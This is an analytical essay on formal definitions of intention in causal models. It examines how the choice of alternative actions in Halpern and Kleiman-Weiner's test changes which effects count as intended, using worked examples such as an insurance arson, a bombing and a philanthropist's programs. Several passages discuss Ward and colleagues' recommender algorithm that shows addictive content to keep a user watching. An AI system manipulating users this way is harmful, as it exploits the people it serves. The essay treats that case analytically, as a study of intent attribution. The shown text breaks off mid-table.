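# Which alternative actions to compare with when testing whether an agent intended an effect

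## What does the test for an intended effect compare?

An agent intends an effect when it acts in order to cause it. It merely foresees an effect when it knows the effect will follow but does not act for the sake of it. Philosophers and lawyers have made this distinction for centuries. More recently, computer scientists have tried to calculate which effects gave an agent a reason to act, based on what it believed, what it valued and what else it could have done. The calculation compares the action the agent performed with one or more alternatives. It is not obvious which alternatives to include, and the choice can change whether the effect counts as intended.

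Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a simple case. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. We can tell the two effects apart by asking, for each one, whether Bob would still set the fire if that effect were going to happen whatever he did. He would not if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway.

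Ethics and law both distinguish intended effects from foreseen side effects. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. The standard example contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who aims at a military target and knows that as many civilians will die. In criminal law, the American Model Penal Code separates acting "purposely", where the result is the person's conscious object, from acting "knowingly", where the person is aware that the result is practically certain. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses the terms direct and oblique intent. Bob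 has direct intent towards the payout and at most oblique intent towards the car. Oblique intent can be enough for a murder conviction in England, so an agent is not excused merely because the test classifies an effect as unintended.

The test concerns only the intention *with which* someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes this sense from planning to do something in the future and from doing something on purpose. AI research has no agreed formal definition of even this sense, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), and Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, called the attempt to find one the road to hell.

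### Causal models and fixing an effect

Causal models give a precise meaning to "it would have happened anyway." A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat's position (1 if it is on the grill, 0 if not). With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because the replacement changes the flame's effects but not its causes.

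Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build their test on such models. (An earlier version, by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, used influence diagrams, a graphical notation for decisions.) One variable stands for the agent's action. A utility function gives a number to every world, that is, to every complete assignment of values to the action and its possible effects. The agent may be unsure which equations hold or what the background conditions are, so it has a probability for each combination of the two, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a causal setting. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

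EU(*a*) = Σ Pr(*s*) × u(the world that *a* produces in *s*), summed over the settings *s*.

Fixing an effect means supposing that the agent does some other action *a′* while the effect's variable keeps the value it would have had under *a*. EU(*a′*; *O*←*a*) is the expected utility of *a′* with all the variables in a set *O* fixed in this way. When the agent is uncertain, the variables are fixed separately in each possible setting, so an effect occurs in exactly the settings where it would have occurred under *a*.

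In an example with invented numbers, the payout is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −2, and he is indifferent to the car. Burning the garage is then worth 8 and leaving it alone is worth 0. With the payout fixed, so that he gets it either way, leaving the garage alone is worth 10, which is more than 8. With the car's destruction fixed instead, leaving the garage alone is still worth 0. The result is the same if Bob regrets the loss of the car. If that loss is worth −1 to him, burning the garage is worth 7 and leaving it alone with the car destroyed anyway is worth −1, so the difference is still 8.

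Fixing requires values for worlds that the model's equations would never produce, such as one where the insurer pays for a garage that is still standing. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds this troubling and asks whether an agent should get the utility of a payout in an impossible situation and, if so, whether the utility function implicitly contains causal information. The answer seems easy for Bob, who would be glad of the money wherever it came from. But when an effect has value only because of how it came about, the person building the model has to assign it a value with little to base it on.

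### The definition

Let *a* be the action the agent performed. The reference set, REF(*a*), contains the alternative actions with which the test compares *a*. It never includes *a* itself, and it can differ from one performed action to another. Under Definition 4.4 of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the agent intends to affect a set of variables *O* by doing *a* if and only if some set *O′*, which contains *O* and may be identical to it, meets two conditions:

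(a) EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*; *O′*←*a*), with the maximum taken over all *a′* in REF(*a*);

(b) for every strict subset *O\** of *O′*, EU(*a*) > max EU(*a′*; *O\**←*a*), with the maximum again taken over REF(*a*).

Condition (a) requires that, with the effects in *O′* fixed, the best action in the reference set is at least as good as the one the agent performed. An *O′* that meets this condition is a sufficient set. Condition (b) requires that no smaller set inside *O′* is sufficient, which makes *O′* a minimal set. The agent intends to affect a given effect if it belongs to at least one minimal set.

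The reference set REF(*a*) appears on the right-hand side of both conditions. Adding an action to the set can raise the maximum but never lower it, so it can make condition (a) easier to satisfy and condition (b) harder.

Condition (b) also requires the performed action *a* to be strictly better than everything in REF(*a*) when nothing is fixed, because the empty set is a strict subset of every other set. On this definition, an agent who is indifferent between *a* and some reference action therefore does not intend any effect by doing *a*.

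In *Contrastive Intentions*, the philosopher Peet (2022) also argues, on quite different grounds, that an intention relates an agent, an action and an alternative. His example is Ben, who takes $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house, discovers a family inside and carries on. Peet argues that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. Under Definition 4.4, however, Ben did not intend to affect whether the family lived, even with stopping as the only alternative. If the family were certain to die either way, stopping would still lose him the money. Peet's argument therefore supports making intention relative to alternatives, but not the way Definition 4.4 uses them.

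### Why one effect at a time is not enough

The test needs supersets and minimality because fixing each effect on its own and checking whether the agent would still act can give the wrong answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with an example about a bomb. Louis stands to inherit if his cousin Rufus dies. He plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is to have lunch with Sibella, and both will die if it goes off. The version used here leaves out the original story's risk of jail and gives Louis just two options, to plant the bomb or not.

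Suppose first that Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Now suppose each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is worth 100 in both cases. The table gives the value of *not* planting it, depending on which deaths happen anyway.

| Deaths fixed | Only Rufus's death has value (100) | Each death is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
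| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first case, fixing Rufus's death raises the value of not planting to 100, the same as planting. Rufus's death on its own is a minimal set, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Fixing both deaths also raises the value to 100, but that set is not minimal, because Rufus's death is enough without Sibella's. Without condition (b), Sibella's death, or any other irrelevant effect, would count as intended merely because it belongs to a sufficient set with an effect that Louis did intend.

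In the second case, if Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the same holds the other way round. A test that fixed one effect at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death, which is absurd. Fixing both deaths raises the value of not planting to 100, and no smaller set does, so the pair is minimal and Louis intends to affect each of them. The definition uses a superset of *O* because, even with *O* fixed, another effect may still give the agent a reason to act.

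Minimal sets can also overlap. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these would be enough on its own, and she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. If each benefit is worth 2 and the donation costs her 3 (the numbers are again invented), donating is worth 3. Keeping the money is worth 2 with one benefit fixed and 4 with two, so every pair of benefits is a minimal set. Each benefit belongs to some pair, so Alice intends each of them. Being on the mailing list belongs to no minimal set, so she does not intend it. Oddly, under the wording of Definition 4.4, Alice does not intend to affect the three benefits *jointly*, because neither the set of all three nor any larger set is minimal. With these numbers, the definition works better as a test of single effects than as a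 description of all her aims together.

### Means, and the choice of variables

The test identifies means as well as ends. In the article on oblique intent, Ashton uses a case from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The owner of a plane can plant a bomb on it for the insurance or go shopping. The payout is worth 100, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths of those on board are worth a negative number *k*. Planting the bomb is therefore worth 100 + *k*. Shopping with the payout fixed is worth 101. Shopping with the explosion fixed is worth 101 + *k*, since the explosion causes both the payout and the deaths. Both are worth more than planting the bomb, so the owner intends to affect the explosion as well as the payout. Shopping with only the deaths fixed is worth 1 + *k*, which is less than planting the bomb, so the deaths are a side effect. This is the right result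 for direct intent, and Ashton adds a separate definition of oblique intent to cover the deaths.

It depends, however, on treating the explosion and the deaths as different variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it round a loop, where it will hit and kill one person, whose body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If the model has a single variable for the death, which stops the trolley, the same agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the person without killing him.

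That suggestion is reasonable but does not remove the difficulty, which writers on double effect call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that they are hard to classify as side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution. Choosing the reference set well will not fix a model whose variables are too coarse or too fine.

### Affecting a variable and bringing about an outcome

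So far, the test identifies which variables an agent intended to affect, but not which values the agent intended them to take. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the example of a surgeon to explain why this matters. A patient has malignant lung cancer, and the surgeon believes that removing part of the lung is the only way to save him. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The surgeon operated to affect whether the patient lived, but he certainly did not intend the patient to die.

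An example shows how the first half of this follows from Definition 4.4. Suppose the operation has a 30% chance of success, the patient will die without it, and the doctor values a cure at 100 and loses 1 by operating. Operating then has an expected value of 29, and not operating has a value of 0. Now suppose the patient's fate is fixed as it would be under the operation, even if the doctor doesn't operate. In the 30% of cases where surgery would have worked, the patient recovers without it, so not operating has an expected value of 30. That is at least as good as 29, so the doctor intends to affect the patient's fate.

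Definition 4.8 deals with the second half. An agent intends to bring about the outcome *O* = *o* by doing *a* if and only if:

(a) the agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a*, in the sense of Definition 4.4;

(b) the agent considers *o* a possible result of *a*;

(c) among all the values of *O* that the agent considers possible under *a*, none has a higher expected utility than *o*.

(The published formula for (c) has a misprint that makes it compare *o* with itself. Ashton's restatement has the correct comparison.) Death and cure are both possible results of the operation, and the doctor prefers a cure, so he intended to bring about a cure. What happened to the patient afterwards makes no difference. The reference set matters here only through condition (a).

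Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are not fully satisfied with this, because someone who buys a lottery ticket would count as intending to win the $5,000,000 jackpot, when it is more natural to say that he hopes to win it. They say the same of a doctor who gives an operation a 30% chance of success. Lawyers have reason to resist an exception for unlikely outcomes. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits his target. If the low odds meant that he did not intend to kill, people could attempt long shots with impunity. For judging conduct, the lawyers' position seems stronger.

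Condition (c) has a more serious problem, which Ward and colleagues illustrate with a recommender algorithm whose score depends on whether a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its best possible score, though it cannot cause this. Definition 4.8 wrongly implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, because that is the best outcome, and does not intend the ordinary watching that it chose its content to produce. Ward and colleagues drop condition (c) and apply the idea of Definition 4.4 directly to particular outcomes, in a version written for policies instead of single actions, but they keep the reference set.

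### Two actions and three

In the calculations above, each agent had two options. Bob could burn the garage or leave it, Louis could plant the bomb or not, and the doctor could operate or not. REF(*a*) cannot contain *a* and needs at least one member for a comparison, so when there are only two options, it consists of the other action.

Now suppose that Bob could also have sold the garage. The reference set for burning it could contain leaving it alone, selling it, or both, and Definition 4.4 doesn't specify which. An agent with *n* available actions has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible reference sets for the one it performed, which is 3 for three actions and 511 for ten. The obvious choice is to include every action the agent could have performed but did not.

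## Why can comparing with every other action give the wrong verdict?

Adding an alternative often makes no difference to the verdict. Suppose Bob could have sold the garage for 5 instead of burning it. He values the garage at 2 and loses it either way, so selling it is worth 3, compared with 8 for burning it and 0 for leaving it alone. With the insurance payout fixed, selling is worth 13 and leaving the garage alone is worth 10, and both are better than burning it. With the destruction of Alice's car fixed, they are worth only 3 and 0, and both are worse than burning it. Bob therefore intends to affect the payout and not the car, whether the reference set contains selling, leaving the garage alone, or both.

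Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that the earlier version of the test compared the performed action with every other action. They reject this as a general rule because of an example about a philanthropist.

### Daniel's schools and clinics

Suppose each school or health clinic Daniel supports is worth 1 to him. Program 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and program 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Either program costs him 1 in overhead. He can also do nothing, which is worth 0. Program 1 is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 and program 2 is worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6, so Daniel chooses program 1.

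The table gives the value of the two alternatives when some effects stay as they would be under program 1. A set of effects is sufficient if keeping those effects the same raises an alternative's value to at least 8.

| Effects fixed | Program 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

Suppose the reference set contains only doing nothing. Fixing the schools raises the value of doing nothing to 5, and fixing the clinics raises it to 4, but neither is enough. Fixing both raises it to 9, because Daniel would get everything he wanted without the overhead. The schools and the clinics together are a minimal set, so he intends to affect both.

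If we also compare with program 2, guaranteeing the 5 schools is enough on its own, because program 2 would then give Daniel those schools and 5 clinics, for a total of 9. The pair is therefore no longer minimal. Guaranteeing the clinics alone still isn't enough, so Daniel intends to affect only the schools.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this result problematic. Their objection rests on intuition, but a strong one, since Daniel values a clinic exactly as much as a school and knows that he is paying for four clinics. Their theory also sets the praise an agent deserves for an outcome at zero if the agent did not intend it, so Daniel would deserve no praise for the clinics.

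One could defend "the schools" as the correct answer to a narrower question, why Daniel chose program 1 rather than program 2, but that defense is harder to accept when the effects are harms. In one version of the bomb example, Louis values Rufus's death and Sibella's death at 50 each, so planting the bomb is worth 100. Suppose he could also have shot Sibella before lunch and left Rufus alive, which would be worth 50. If Rufus's death is fixed, shooting Sibella is worth 100, so fixing his death is enough on its own to make another action as good as planting the bomb. If only Sibella's death is fixed, shooting her and doing nothing are each worth 50. Definition 4.4 then implies that Louis did not intend to affect whether Sibella died, merely because he had a second way of killing her.

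### How an extra alternative removes an intention

We can derive the general pattern from condition (a) of Definition 4.4. The highest value in the reference set is at least EU(*a*) exactly when the value of one or more of its members is. A set of effects is therefore sufficient under a large reference set exactly when it is sufficient under at least one of that set's members taken alone. If Suff(*R*) stands for all the sufficient sets under a reference set *R*, then

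Suff(REF(*a*)) = the union of Suff({*a′*}) over all *a′* in REF(*a*).

When Daniel compares program 1 with doing nothing, the only sufficient set is {schools, clinics}. When he compares it with program 2, the sufficient sets are {schools} and {schools, clinics}. The union of the two results contains both sets, and only {schools} is minimal.

Adding alternatives can create new sufficient sets but never removes existing ones. If a new sufficient set lies inside a set that was minimal, the larger set is no longer minimal. Effects that are in the larger set but not the smaller one then no longer count as intended, unless they belong to another minimal set.

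It also follows that any set that is minimal under a large reference set is minimal under at least one action in that reference set alone. The set must be sufficient for one of those actions, and no smaller set inside it can be sufficient for that action or any other in the reference set. Comparing with every action at once can therefore lose intentions that appear in one-to-one comparisons, but it can't add any that are missing from all of them.

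The arithmetic shows which alternatives are likely to do this. Daniel's utility is a sum, and the schools and clinics don't affect each other, so fixing the schools removes them from the comparison. The schools are then sufficient on their own if the alternative does at least as well as program 1 on clinics and overhead combined. Program 2 does, because it supports one more clinic for the same overhead, but doing nothing loses 4 clinics to save 1 in overhead. Daniel no longer counts as intending to support clinics, because a program he rejected would have supported one more.

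Adding another rejected program can restore the intention to support clinics. Suppose program 3 would support 6 schools and 1 clinic, again with an overhead of 1, so that it is worth 6. With 4 clinics fixed, program 3 is worth 6 + 4 − 1 = 9, so the clinics are now sufficient on their own. With programs 2 and 3 and doing nothing in the reference set, {schools} and {clinics} are both minimal, and Daniel intends to affect both. He chose the same program in all three cases, and it was worth the same to him. Yet he intended to support clinics when his only alternative was to do nothing, stopped intending it when program 2 became available, and intended it again when program 3 did.

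So adding options to the menu does not always make the verdict worse. If Daniel could choose any number of schools up to 5 and any number of clinics up to 4, his options would include 4 schools and 4 clinics, which makes {schools} sufficient, and 5 schools and 3 clinics, which makes {clinics} sufficient. Both effects would then count as intended. The wrong verdict comes from options missing from the menu, and a philanthropist's intentions should not depend on which other programs charities happen to offer.

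### Options Daniel would never take

The problem is easier to see if we change the number of clinics in program 2, as in the next table. Program 2 always supports 2 schools and costs 1, and the reference set always contains both program 2 and doing nothing.

| Clinics in program 2 | Value of program 2 | Value with 5 schools fixed | What Daniel intends to affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | Schools and clinics |
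| 4 | 5 | 8 | Schools |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | Schools |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | Schools |
| 7 | 8 | 11 | Neither |

With 4 clinics, program 2 supports as many clinics as program 1 and three fewer schools for the same overhead, so Daniel has no reason to consider it. Yet if program 2 supported 3 clinics, he would count as intending to support the clinics in program 1.

The problem here resembles a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle about choices in decision theory. If someone prefers apple pie to blueberry, learning that there is also cherry should not make him order the blueberry. Daniel's choices respect this principle, and only the verdict about his intention changes. He prefers program 1 to doing nothing in every row, and he strictly prefers it to program 2 in every row except the last.

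The economist Amartya Sen argued that a choice can reasonably depend on the menu of options, but this doesn't help to defend the verdict on Daniel. A polite guest may refuse the last apple in a basket but take one if there are two, because taking the last one would be greedy. The second apple changes what taking an apple means to the guest, so a good model of the guest would give the act a different utility in the two cases. Program 1, however, has the same effects and the same utility in every row of the table.

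### When another action is just as good

In the last row, program 2 is worth 8, the same as program 1. The empty set is therefore sufficient, and condition (b) implies that Daniel intends nothing. The same happens when the reference set contains an action better than the performed one.

The verdict can be wrong even when the two actions differ only trivially. Suppose Daniel can pay for program 1 through either of two banks and doesn't care which. If paying through the second bank is in the reference set for paying through the first, then by this test he intends neither to support schools nor to support clinics. Nearly every action has such duplicates. He could sign the form in blue ink or black, or send it a minute later. If we took "every other action" literally and described actions finely enough, hardly anyone would count as intending anything.

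A change of a hundredth of a unit of utility can also switch the verdict from intending neither effect to intending both. Suppose the second bank charges a tiny fee, so that using it is worth 7.99, and the only other alternative is doing nothing. Fixing no effects is then not enough. Fixing the schools and the clinics together makes doing nothing worth 9, so Daniel again intends to affect both.

Leaving the empty set out of condition (b) makes things worse. Ashton's restatement of the definition leaves it out, because (b) then covers only those smaller sets that still contain the effects we are asking about. With the second bank available at no extra charge, fixing any effect, even the colour of the form, leaves the second bank worth 8, so every effect in the model counts as intended.

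Ashton's wording gives the wrong verdict even without a tie. In his example of the plane owner, planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*, where *k* is the negative value of the deaths. With the payout and the deaths both fixed, shopping is worth 101 + *k*, which is more, so fixing both is enough. The only smaller set that still contains the deaths is the deaths alone, and fixing those is not enough. Under this wording, the owner therefore intends to affect whether the people on board die, contrary to Ashton's own conclusion. Condition (b) has to cover the smaller sets that leave out the effect in question, including the empty set.

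### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing", Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish picking from choosing. To choose among options is to take one in a way "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", according to their definition as quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*. When options are tied, so that a person is indifferent between them, the person can only pick, as a shopper does when taking one can from a row of identical soup cans.

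Pettigrew, reviewing Ullmann-Margalit's *Normal Rationality*, reports that she and Morgenbesser thought people choose without a preference more often than we expect. Options rarely match in every respect, but the differences we know about often don't affect their value to us, and we don't know about the others. People also adopt rules to make these decisions quickly, such as always taking the can on the left. Pettigrew notes that this is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour, because taking the left-hand can every week doesn't show that a shopper prefers it.

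This suggests what goes wrong when Daniel has two banks. The shopper has no reason to take the left-hand can rather than the right-hand one, but she has a reason to take a can rather than go home without soup. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011) describes an agent as surveying the options and selecting on the basis of reasons. When the reasons don't single out one option, some cause unrelated to reasons settles the choice. Daniel's reasons for supporting program 1 eliminated doing nothing, but not the second bank. To discover those reasons, we have to compare what he did with an option they eliminated.

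Some choices are harder to describe with a single utility function. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses cases in which an agent has reasons for each option and weighing them doesn't settle the choice, yet picking arbitrarily seems wrong. A choice between two careers might be an example. A single utility function has to rank one career above the other or make them equal. If the person building the model makes them equal and includes both among the alternatives, the test wrongly implies that someone who became a doctor after agonising for months intended nothing by it.

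Ties also affect Ward and colleagues' proposed successor to Definition 4.4. In the basic version of their recommender example, where the user never falls asleep, the algorithm can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the algorithm can tell which. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference. The algorithm gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It can therefore get the best possible expected utility, 1, from either of two policies, or rules for what to show. It can always match the user's preference, or it can always show addictive content.

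Ward and colleagues conclude that an algorithm with the addictive policy intentionally causes the user to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if the user were going to watch anyway. Their definition requires an alternative only to be equally good, so this conclusion follows only if the reference set leaves out the matching policy. If the set includes it, the matching policy is as good as the addictive one even without holding any outcome fixed, and the algorithm intends nothing. It would be perverse to say that the algorithm didn't intend to keep the user watching because it could have done so in a harmless way.

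Elsewhere in their paper, they also define intention by behaviour, so that an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. To prove that this definition agrees with the one based on utility, they assume that the agent always makes the best choice and that it chooses a policy over an alternative only if the policy is strictly better. The second assumption excludes ties, so the proof does not cover an algorithm that shows addictive content even though matching the user's preference would do equally well.

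### Mistakes and second-best choices

Now suppose Daniel chooses program 2, with 2 schools and 5 clinics. Program 1 is worth 8 and program 2 is worth 6, so program 1 is better with nothing fixed. If program 1 is in the reference set, the test therefore implies that Daniel intends to affect neither the schools nor the clinics. This is plainly wrong, since he paid for both and wanted them to exist. If doing nothing is the only alternative, the test gives the sensible answer that he intends to affect both. Doing nothing is worth 2 with the schools fixed, 5 with the clinics fixed and 7 with both fixed, so it is better than program 2 only when both are fixed.

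The test can handle a false belief, because expected utility depends on the agent's own beliefs. If Daniel misread the brochure and thought that program 2 supported 7 schools, its expected utility for him would be 11, making it his best option. Comparing it with program 1 and with doing nothing would then show that he intended to affect both the schools and the clinics. The test fails when he has the facts right and still does not choose the best option, perhaps because he added up the numbers wrongly or acted on impulse.

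Or Daniel may have been *satisficing*, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. If he wants a program worth at least 5 and program 2 is the first on the list, he may take it and stop there. He has a good reason for supporting it, but because program 1 is better, comparing with every action implies that he intends nothing.

Comparing with every other action would let a criminal deny intent because he had mistakenly passed up a more profitable plan, which would be a strange defence. In Ashton's example, suppose the owner knew he could also sell the plane for 100, but he muddled his sums and planted the bomb. Selling the plane is worth 100 and planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*, which is less because *k* is negative. If the reference set includes the sale, the owner did not intend to affect even the insurance payout. Ashton's definition of oblique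 intent applies only to an agent who intends some other outcome, so the deaths would not be obliquely intended either.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can reply that they only claim to describe agents who maximise expected utility, so mistakes and satisficing are outside the scope of their definition. Ashton considers it a strong assumption that agents maximise expected utility, because real agents may have limited rationality. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves say it is not clear that maximising expected utility is the right way to decide, and suggest studying other rules, such as choosing the action with the best worst case. An agent who followed that rule would often pass over the action with the highest expected utility, and the test would then give the wrong verdict, as it does for Daniel. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of ties, because an agent who maximises expected utility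 can still have two equally good options.

### Intending an action

The assumption is even more visible in Definition 4.1, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use to decide whether an agent intended the *action* itself. An agent intended an action *a* if three conditions hold:

- the agent performed *a*;
- the agent had at least two possible actions;
- no possible action had a higher expected utility than *a*.

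The definition is meant to separate intended actions from accidents. Someone with epilepsy does not intend to have a seizure, because the person can do nothing else at that moment. Ashton's own definitions of intent for algorithms also require that the agent could have acted otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this requirement to Donald Davidson's example of a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. They would say that he did not intend to let go, because he had no alternative at that moment. When someone acts at gunpoint, the answer depends on whether the model includes refusing and being shot as a possible action.

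Definition 4.1 has no reference set. It compares the action with everything the agent could have done, and the action only has to be one of the best. Comparing with every action under Definition 4.4 is stricter, because the action must then be the single best one. When Daniel pays through one of two equally good banks, he intends that action under Definition 4.1. But if the reference set for Definition 4.4 includes the second bank, he intends no effect by it. Together, the definitions then imply that he gives away his money intentionally without intending to achieve anything by it.

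The two definitions conflict in the opposite direction when Daniel deliberately takes program 2. Definition 4.1 implies that he didn't intend to support it, so it treats a careless decision like a seizure. If we then follow Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's advice and use doing nothing as the only alternative in Definition 4.4, the smaller reference set corrects the verdict on the effects but can't correct the verdict on the action. The definitions then imply that Daniel intends to affect the schools and clinics by an action that he didn't intend to perform.

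### Requiring a strict improvement

A natural repair is to make the test stricter, so that a set of effects is sufficient only if fixing it makes some alternative *better* than the performed action, not merely as good. In the formulas, "≤" becomes "<" in condition (a), and ">" becomes "≥" in condition (b).

This works for Daniel's two banks. Paying through the second bank is worth 8 whether the schools, the clinics, both or neither are fixed, so it is never an improvement. Doing nothing is worth 9 when both are fixed, which is an improvement. The schools and the clinics therefore form a minimal set, and Daniel intends to affect both.

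But the strict version works only because of the overhead. If supporting a program cost nothing, program 1 would be worth 9, and so would doing nothing with both effects fixed. No set would be sufficient, and Daniel would intend nothing, even with only one bank. The original test handles costless actions correctly, so the strict version gets wrong some cases that the original gets right. In the bomb example, planting the bomb costs Louis nothing. With both deaths fixed, doing nothing is worth 100, the same as planting the bomb, so on the strict version he intends neither death. The recommender algorithm has the same problem, because none of its options has a cost and no policy can do better than an expected utility of 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that pulling the lever in the loop version of the trolley problem may or may not have a small cost. That difference would change the strict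 version's verdict but not the original test's.

The strict version doesn't help with mistakes or satisficing. If Daniel takes program 2, program 1 is still better by 2 with nothing fixed, so the empty set is still sufficient. The strict version also hardly affects the lost intention to support clinics, since it only moves the boundaries by one clinic in the table that varies program 2. Daniel would now intend to affect both the schools and the clinics when program 2 supports 4 clinics, and only the schools when it supports 5, 6 or 7.

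A better repair for ties and second-best choices is to keep the original inequalities and remove from the reference set every action at least as good as the performed one. This fits the idea that the shopper had reason to reject going home without soup, but not to reject the other cans. The second bank drops out, and so does program 1 when Daniel takes program 2, which leaves only doing nothing in each case. For the recommender algorithm, the matching policy drops out, while worse policies, such as always showing comedy, remain. If the user were certain to watch, always showing comedy would be as good as the addictive policy, so the algorithm intends the watching. The rule fails when an agent takes the action it considers worst, because no alternatives remain. It also still doesn't count Daniel as intending to support clinics in the original example. Program 2 is worse than program 1, so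 it stays in the reference set, and the schools are still sufficient on their own.

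## Does comparing with one alternative at a time help?

Definition 4.4 doesn't count Daniel as intending to support clinics because it mixes his reasons for rejecting two different alternatives. He prefers program 1 to doing nothing because of the schools and the clinics together, but he prefers it to program 2 because of the schools alone. We could avoid mixing these reasons by comparing program 1 with each alternative separately.

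### Pooling and collecting

Definition 4.4 *pools* the alternatives. We hold some effects fixed, take whichever reference action is then best, and then look for minimal sets. We can instead find the minimal sets against each alternative as if it were the only one, and then *collect* the results. An agent then intends to affect whatever belongs to a minimal set in at least one comparison.

In an appendix, Ward and colleagues come close to the second method, though their own definition for policies fits either. They restate the 2018 test so that an agent intends to influence a variable with respect to one alternative policy, but they do not say how to combine the results from several policies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also make separate comparisons when they measure blame. They calculate how blameworthy an action is for an outcome relative to each alternative, then take the highest value.

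Collecting gives the right verdict on Daniel. Comparing with doing nothing puts the schools and the clinics on the list, and comparing with program 2 gives the schools again, so he intends to affect both. Further alternatives can't change this, because a new comparison can only add effects to the list. Daniel would still intend to support clinics whether program 2 supported 3 clinics or 7.

Ties don't change the list either. If Daniel could pay through a second bank that is just as good, the empty set is sufficient in that comparison, so the comparison adds nothing. A better alternative also leaves the list unchanged. If Daniel takes program 2 by mistake, the comparison with program 1 adds nothing, while the comparison with doing nothing adds both the schools and the clinics. Collecting therefore handles ties and mistakes just as well as removing the alternatives that are at least as good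 does, and both methods fail when an agent takes the worst action.

### Making tea to save the house

Collecting attributes too many intentions. Suppose an agent makes a cup of tea, which is worth 1 to her. She could also have done nothing, worth 0, or burned her house down, worth −100. The table shows the value of these two alternatives when different effects are fixed. A set of effects is sufficient only if fixing it raises an alternative's value to 1.

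| Effects fixed | Doing nothing | Burning the house down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −100 |
| She has tea | 1 | −99 |
| The house is intact | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The tea alone is a minimal set when the alternative is doing nothing. When the alternative is arson, the set must include both the tea and the house, because she would still be missing her tea if only the house were safe. Combining these results implies that she made tea partly to keep her house standing, which is absurd. Pooling the alternatives avoids this. Fixing the tea makes doing nothing as good as making tea, so the tea and the house together are no longer a minimal set, and she intends only the tea.

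The list of false intentions can grow very long. If utility is a sum and the effects don't influence one another, comparing with an alternative that is worse on every effect makes every effect count as intended, because the alternative would still be worse if even one were left out. If she could have smashed the twelve plates in her kitchen instead of making tea, she would count as making tea in order to preserve each plate.

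Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meet a similar problem with blame. Suppose a man does nothing and Tom lives, though the man could have shot Tom at no cost to himself. By their formula, the man's degree of blameworthiness for Tom's being alive is 1, the highest possible. Because the outcome is good, this could be read as praise instead, but they find it strange to praise someone for doing the obvious thing. So for praise, they compare the action only with the default.

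Pooling doesn't always solve the problem, though. It gave the right answer about the tea because burning the house down also meant going without tea. Suppose the third option is instead to make the tea and then burn the house down, which is worth −99. Fixing the house raises this to 1, the same as just making tea, so the house is now a minimal set on its own. Fixing the tea still makes doing nothing worth 1. The pooled test then has two minimal sets, {tea} and {house}, so by this test she again intends to preserve the house.

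The next table sets these cases beside Daniel's. In each row, the reference set contains doing nothing and one other alternative.

| Action and other alternative | Against doing nothing | Against the other alternative | Pooled | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1; program 2 | Schools, clinics | Schools | Schools | Schools, clinics |
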